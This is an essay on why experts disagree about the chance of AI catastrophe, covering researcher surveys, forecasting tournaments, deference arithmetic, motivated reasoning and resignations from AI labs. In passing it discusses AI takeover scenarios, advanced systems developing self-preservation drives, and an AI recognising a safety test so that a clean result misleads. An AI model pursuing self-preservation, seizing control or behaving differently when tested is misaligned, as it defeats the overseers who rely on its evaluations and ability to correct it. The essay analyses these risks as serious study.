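### How far apart the experts are

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In the autumn of 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. Another group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19 percent.

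The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The survey from the year before showed the same pattern, which suggests that many of the answers were rough guesses. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argued that researchers will write down a number if a survey asks for one, but that it doesn't represent a probability they hold. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers doubt such polls are a good way to judge the danger.

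The respondents were also much too cautious about progress. Their combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Three years later, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Someone who defers to the 2023 survey may be deferring to views the respondents no longer hold.

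In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities of doom. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

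The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Reading a short article about AI risk had no clear effect on either group.

People who work on AI risk give much higher numbers. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a survey sent to about 117 of them in May 2021, of whom 44 replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean about 40. When he asked about the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research, the median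 was 20 percent. Both questions cover more than catastrophe as defined here, since a mediocre future under human control could count. The answers ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent, so even long familiarity with the arguments had not led them to agree.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert estimated a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 1 percent. These figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, not just AI.

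Some participants criticised the discussion in comments on Astral Codex Ten. One, who believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, said only about a third of his group took part in the debate. Another complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

The later adversarial collaboration is better evidence because its participants spent much longer on AI. The sceptics typically worked on the project for 80 hours and the worried participants for 31, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics still ended at 0.12 percent and the worried participants at 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but half of those six credited the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4, not what the sceptics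 had said. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so these numbers don't show what experts in general think.

Much of that gap concerns timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed humans at almost all economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The worried group put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics at 30 percent.

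The sceptics' 0.12 percent is a poor guide to what they think would happen once superhuman AI exists, because they don't expect it until long after 2100. Their 30 percent is more relevant, though it includes outcomes much milder than catastrophe.

The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used an even lower bar for disaster, under which a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as "catastrophic." In late 2025, it asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and they gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. The results therefore show widespread concern but don't give a probability of doom.

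### Experts who have raised the alarm

Christiano has long been a leading alternative to Yudkowsky for people who take alignment seriously but doubt that doom is nearly certain. In April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with no deadline. In November 2026, two months after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems make the decisions that matter and an ordinary person, or even the US president, could no more stop them than one citizen could stop the US military. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

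Christiano gave numbers a few days later in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers go ahead at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the three-year risk near 50 percent if AI companies take no proactive steps.

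These figures have risen partly because he thinks superhuman AI may be close. He gives it about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development doesn't slow down. Assuming "significantly more than 10 percent" means 15 to 20 percent, and that a takeover requires superhuman AI, his estimates imply a 45 to 60 percent risk if such AI arrives within the year. That risk, which excludes any takeover after the year ends, is very high but well short of 95 percent.

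In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade, but judged the risk from current systems to be low. The Center for AI Safety reported this in its newsletter, *AISN #81*. Half of the respondents to the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5 percent or less, and most of them were answering a question with no time limit.

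Pessimists may say that the experts are moving toward their view, so nobody should defer to what those experts believed three years ago. That is a good reason to use the experts' latest estimates. Someone who expects those estimates to keep rising should already defer to the level they expect the estimates to reach. But they need a reason to expect that level to be near-certainty, since Christiano has become far more worried without becoming nearly certain.

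### What deference does to an extreme estimate

Suppose a pessimist's own reasoning gives 99 percent. They then decide that there is a 30 percent chance that a group of experts who say 10 percent have judged the risk better. Their overall estimate is:

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10% = 72.3%

Even logarithmic pooling would give an estimate of only about 93 percent. With linear pooling, the pessimist can remain nearly certain only by giving the group a weight of 4.5 percent or less. In Elga's terms, they would have to expect to be the one who is right in about 21 out of 22 such disagreements.

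If we replace the group with one that estimates 50 percent, roughly Christiano's latest position, the limit rises to about 8 percent. The next table applies the same rule to pessimists and to Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate for misaligned AI is 2.6 percent.

| Own estimate | Other group's estimate | Result with 5% weight on the group | 30% weight | 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 94.6% | 72.3% | 54.5% |
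| 99% | 50% | 96.6% | 84.3% | 74.5% |
| 2.6% | 10% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| 2.6% | 99% | 7.4% | 31.5% | 50.8% |

An optimist who uses deference to argue against the pessimists must also accept the last two rows, as Bentham's Bulldog himself pointed out. Suppose someone at 1 percent comes to think there is a 90 percent chance that 1 percent is right, an 8 percent chance that zero is, and a 2 percent chance that 30 percent is. Their estimate should rise to 1.5 percent, even though they gave zero four times as much weight as 30 percent. Someone who starts at 0.01 percent and gives just 1 percent weight to a group at 10 percent should multiply their estimate by eleven.

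Bentham's Bulldog listed several people he respects who are far more worried than he is, including Ord at about 10 percent and the researcher Carl Shulman at 20. He stayed at 2.6 percent, partly because he thought deferring in this way would have served him badly on other existential risks, and partly because people with high estimates hold unusual views on many related questions. A pessimist could ignore him for much the same reasons. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms replies that Bentham's Bulldog should be closer to Ord by his own standards.

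### Reasons to give the others less weight

The pessimist's most direct defence is that the researchers who disagree aren't peers. Field's survey gives this some support. About 63 percent of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the power-seeking theory behind the standard case for doom, or knew only the name. Someone who has never considered an argument is not a peer in judging it. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, only 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

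The link between knowledge and worry is weaker than it sounds. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People who are already worried may also be the ones who read about alignment. And the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they aren't peers either.

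Even if the pessimist ignores everyone who doesn't know the arguments, Christiano, Carlsmith and most of the alignment researchers in Bensinger's survey know them well and give estimates far below 99 percent. The pessimist can partly answer this with Elga's view that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so many connected questions that neither has much reason to see the other as a peer. The adversarial collaboration found similarly connected disagreements about AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. But this reasoning lets both sides keep their estimates, and it gives someone who hasn't taken a side no reason to prefer the pessimists.

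A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared deferring to a pilot with deferring to a professional stock picker. Both know far more than laypeople, but only the pilot's knowledge reliably leads to success. Nobody has a record like the pilot's in predicting AI doom. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and that neither group did better than extending the current trend. This weakens the case for deferring to any expert, but it also weakens a pessimist's grounds for thinking their own forecast is more reliable.

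Harms objects to this way of arguing. He points out that whether Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident has no bearing on whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, and that Bentham's Bulldog knows almost nothing about the experiences behind their confidence. Both points are true, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments deserve attention in their own right. But a reader can't inspect those years of experience either, so the pessimists' confidence is testimony to the reader, as is the lower confidence of other researchers who have also spent years on the problem.

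Another reason to discount a large group is that its members' opinions may not be independent. If they read the same papers and share the same assumptions, they can all make the same mistake. When the errors of n people have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, Field's 111 respondents are worth about nine independent opinions, and the 2,778 in the 2023 survey are worth about ten. So a pessimist is right not to defer to a survey just because it is large. But twenty close colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2 independent opinions. MIRI's researchers have worked together for years, so their agreement with one another adds little to the case any one of them makes.

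Deference can make estimates less independent. If Alice lowers her estimate because of Bob, and Carol then counts Alice and Bob as separate witnesses, Carol has counted Bob's opinion twice. Alexander suggested that people could act on an estimate that takes others' views into account, while separately recording the estimate they reach by their own reasoning. Surveys would be more useful if they asked for both. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. The organisers think this is mostly because trusted peers changing their minds would signal important new information, but it also shows how easily estimates within a group can move together.

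The last argument against lowering the estimate is that the average across worldviews already includes the other researchers' arguments. Someone who gives weight to gradual takeoff and easier alignment has considered most of what the moderates say. If they gave those worldviews extra weight because people they respect hold them, lowering the estimate again would count the same disagreement twice. But if they set the weights using the arguments alone, the disagreement is new evidence that they may have judged those arguments badly.

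One way to tell whether an estimate already accounts for other researchers' disagreement is to imagine reading the same arguments without knowing who believed them. The person in the original worked example gives the three hopeful worldviews a total weight of 15 percent and is 89.9 percent sure of catastrophe. Suppose they would have given these worldviews only 5 percent, divided equally, if they hadn't known who held them. They would then have been about 96 percent sure. Their estimate is already below near-certainty because they respect the people who disagree, so they shouldn't lower it again for the same reason.

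## Charges of motivated reasoning

Pessimists also suspect that optimists either cannot face the danger or profit from ignoring it, while optimists suspect that pessimists are influenced by a community that rewards alarm. Anyone can invent such an explanation for an opponent's view, so it matters which number in the average the explanation would change, and by how much.

Motivated reasoning is letting what you want to be true affect how you handle evidence. Selection effects work on groups. If people join or stay in a group because of what they already believe, the group's average opinion will be skewed even if every member reasons perfectly. Members can reduce motivated reasoning by thinking carefully, but they can't learn that way what the people who left would have said.

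### What the experiments found

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a saliva test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Each student wet a strip of yellow paper and watched for a colour change, but none of the strips changed. The researchers had told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students in the second group waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, and more of them tested themselves again.

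In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted, even though the researchers varied which method was paired with which result. A 2019 review of 51 experiments by Ditto and others found about as much of this bias among American liberals as among conservatives.

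Some of this behaviour is sensible. A healthy student has good reason to be surprised by a bad result, and people should check surprising results more carefully. The effect on beliefs may also be smaller than the effect on criticism. In three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushed people further the other way.

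For AI, it is also hard to say which conclusion is unwelcome. People don't want to die, but someone who has predicted doom for twenty years may not want to be publicly wrong. The experiments show that people in general scrutinize unwelcome claims more closely, but not that any particular pessimist or optimist has done so.

### The charges against optimists

The best evidence of motivated optimism comes from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who admits to it in *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies. He writes that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. This is one man's memory of his own motives, but he had no obvious reason to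 invent it.

People who work at AI companies also have money and careers at stake. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit after three and a half years and criticised the company's confidence that it can solve problems as they come up (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). He did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling them smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices".

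If pay were the main cause of optimism, people in industry should be much more optimistic than academics. Field asked both groups to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Industry staff averaged 3.57, slightly above the academics' 3.27. The survey included few people from industry, and some academics may hope for a job there, so this is only weak evidence that pay matters less than pessimists suppose.

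Optimists also face a simpler charge of wishful thinking. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training an AI in a wide enough range of situations will teach it the right values, and Harms calls this wishful thinking in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. In another online discussion, a commenter warned an optimistic writer that start-up founders talk themselves into believing they will succeed. The writer answered that AI safety experts are self-selected for pessimism. Someone else said that people often call themselves pessimists about AI, and nobody takes the word as proof of bias.

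People may also find the end of the world too strange to take seriously. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky observed that people who would never hurt a child can hear about human extinction and ask whether the species deserves to survive. A MIRI employee has admitted that an AI uprising sounds weird even to him, and that he needed time and people to talk to before he could weigh the arguments properly. This strangeness could explain why many people dismiss the risk when they first hear of it, but it doesn't explain well the views of moderates like Christiano, who have thought about the danger for years.

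### The charges against pessimists

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explains why estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070 make him uneasy. His own estimate was about 10 percent.

Much of his case is about selection. A small, intelligent community has spent years building arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put as much effort into finding counterarguments. People who find the case for doom absurd usually move on to something else. If asked for objections, they would probably give weak ones that the community has already answered, but their objections might be much better if they spent years working on them.

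A member of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders' arguments can look stronger than they are, even to a fair-minded reader. The forecaster added that such an imbalance doesn't make a view false. Defenders of evolution are right, and they also have long lists of answers to creationists.

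Sempere also suspects that social pressure raises estimates of AI risk. He noticed that people's estimates often rise when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he thinks isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept ideas, true or false. He had seen this when he took part in a rationality camp for young people, which the Center for Applied Rationality ran until 2019. He quotes a cofounder of the center who said, after leaving, that its workshops had partly been a way to feel important and to make people afraid of AI.

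This serious accusation comes from one former insider, and others remember the workshops differently. The MIRI employee who replied to Sempere said he had attended two and that neither seemed dishonest. Sempere warns that he is largely reacting to views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still holds.

The MIRI employee also had a good answer to the point about effort. He argued that an imbalance in effort matters a lot when people are looking for the tenth argument on a subject, but much less when they are looking for the thousandth, because few important ones are left to find. He thought the wider culture pressured people to dismiss the risk more than his own community pressured them to accept it, and he had published a list of reasons to worry less. Sempere replied that MIRI paid the employee to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone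 to refute it.

The MIRI employee then said that critics can accuse pessimists of filtering the evidence if they publish mostly arguments for doom, and of not really believing in doom if they publish as many arguments for hope. No pessimist can be credible to a critic who reasons both ways. Sempere answered that a group's output can be lopsided without anyone hiding anything, and that experiments or proofs would still change his mind, though "fuzzy arguments" would do so much less. Discounting the arguments most open to judgement seems right, but they include most of the arguments for hope.

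Field's survey fits the selection explanation, in which people who think the danger is imaginary rarely choose careers in preventing it. Safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at only 1.57 on average, far lower than everyone else did. But they were about 9 percent of the sample, and Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship programme. The other respondents may also be less worried because they know less, so the gap alone can't show whether selection or knowledge caused it.

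### How resignations change both groups

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after a total of three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate but not fake, and said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his Anthropic equity to leave.

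Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Robinson then resigned in early October, and a few days later Bengio asked everyone who puts safety first to leave these companies.

Departures like these can change each group's average belief without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical company, 20 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 60 percent and 80 put it at 10 percent, while all ten members of a campaign group put it at 90 percent. If ten of the worried researchers join the campaigners, the company's average falls from 20 to 15.6 percent. The campaigners' average also falls, from 90 to 75 percent, because the newcomers are less worried than the existing members. The average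 across all 110 people stays at 26.4 percent.

If many worried staff take Bengio's advice and leave, reassurance from those who remain will become less informative. For now, many worried staff are still there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. One of them, Hubinger, added that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Coxon told TIME that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible (Booth, 2026, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). Staying at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that a person thinks the risk is low.

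### What a charge of bias can change

Bias cannot make a valid argument invalid. If a pessimist publishes a proof, readers can check it regardless of what the pessimist hoped to find. But when a group asks readers to trust its judgement, readers need to know how the facts affect what the group reports.

Suppose someone gives the pessimistic worldview a weight of 30 percent and then hears a group's verdict. The table shows the weight they would give it after hearing from each of three imaginary groups.

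| Group | Chance it reports high risk if pessimism is right | Chance if pessimism is wrong | Weight after it reports high risk | Weight after it reports low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful panel | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Committed pessimists | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Committed optimists | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |

The committed pessimists would report high risk almost regardless of the facts, so that report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 and barely changes the weight. If they reported low risk, the weight would fall sharply.

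Someone who discovers that a group is biased should return to the probability they held before listening to it, but go no lower. For example, a reader who decides that MIRI's confidence is worthless as testimony has lost a reason to expect doom, but the bias isn't evidence that humanity will survive.

Harms calls it ad hominem to attack Yudkowsky and Soares for their confidence, and that objection is right for the arguments in their book. But the evidence from their long, failed search for a solution relies partly on someone's judgment that each proposal was hopeless, and a person who expected failure might have rejected a good one.

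Motivated reasoning could change the risk estimate a lot. In the earlier example, the search had a 10 percent chance of failing if alignment is easier, so its failure cut the weight on that world from 20 percent to under 3. Now suppose that biased searchers would have dismissed a workable method half the time. The chance of an apparent failure in the easier world rises to 55 percent, and the weight on that world falls only to about 13 percent. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe in that world and 99 percent otherwise, the overall risk is 89 percent instead of 97. The 50 percent dismissal rate is invented, and a critic would need evidence for it, such as a rejected method that later worked.

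Harms himself makes personal charges, calling many leaders of AI companies wildly reckless and saying they care more about engagement and profit than about careful training. This is a fair argument about the risk, which depends partly on what those leaders will do, because their motives help predict their actions. Their motives would not help us judge whether an alignment method they published works.

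### Checking for bias in your own weights

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people usually ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones. People can apply one standard to both by imagining that the evidence had come out the other way. A pessimist who dismisses a clean safety test because the AI may have recognised the test should ask whether they would have dismissed a bad result on the same grounds. An optimist who blames a bad result on an unrealistic test should ask whether they would have trusted a good result from it. The same check applies to anyone who demands a detailed mechanism from only one side.

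One critic of high estimates complained that pessimists answer each reason for hope with an argument of varying quality, then ignore that hope completely. Suppose five separate hopes each start with a weight of 10 percent, and each has a rebuttal that is 80 percent likely to be sound. The rebuttals should leave 2 percent on each hope, or 10 percent in total. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent when one of these hopes is correct, together they add 8 points to the chance of survival, which is too much for doom to be near-certain. A related habit is to treat any force, however small, as overwhelming, so that a law that would miss one dangerous project counts as useless.

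It also helps to write down every weight and risk before calculating the total, and to keep that first version. People will often dislike the total and want to revise it, which is legitimate if each revision has a reason that would have seemed good beforehand. But they should be suspicious if five revisions in a row all move the total back towards their starting number, since unrelated corrections would do that only about 3 percent of the time. Alexander admits that he may simply be attached to his 20 percent, and this record can reveal that kind of attachment.

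The last check is to look for people who changed their views against their own interests. Bengio did this after ChatGPT, when changing his mind meant doubting his life's work. His appeal to company staff is a weaker example, since he now runs a non-profit, LawZero, that needs researchers and recently received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* treats Robinson as an unusually credible witness because he joined OpenAI sceptical of both the hype and the doom and came to take catastrophic risk seriously. Its writer, Josh Marshall, also wondered whether Robinson had simply absorbed his colleagues' assumptions. Sempere moved in the opposite direction, leaving behind the views of a community he had belonged to.

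It is easy to give too much weight to resignations in protest, because the people who stay don't make the news. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each of whom has a 3 in 1,000 chance of resigning in protest if the danger is extreme and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is moderate. The resignation of one employee picked in advance is three times as likely if the danger is extreme, a likelihood ratio of 3. But the chance that at least one of the thousand resigns is 95 percent if the danger is extreme and 63 percent if it is moderate, so learning only that somebody resigned has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

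The people who changed their minds stopped short of near-certainty. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at "more than 10 percent", and Robinson concluded that he could no longer be sure the arguments for catastrophic risk were wrong. Such testimony is strong evidence against an estimate as low as LeCun's, but it gives little reason to raise an estimate from 50 percent to 95.
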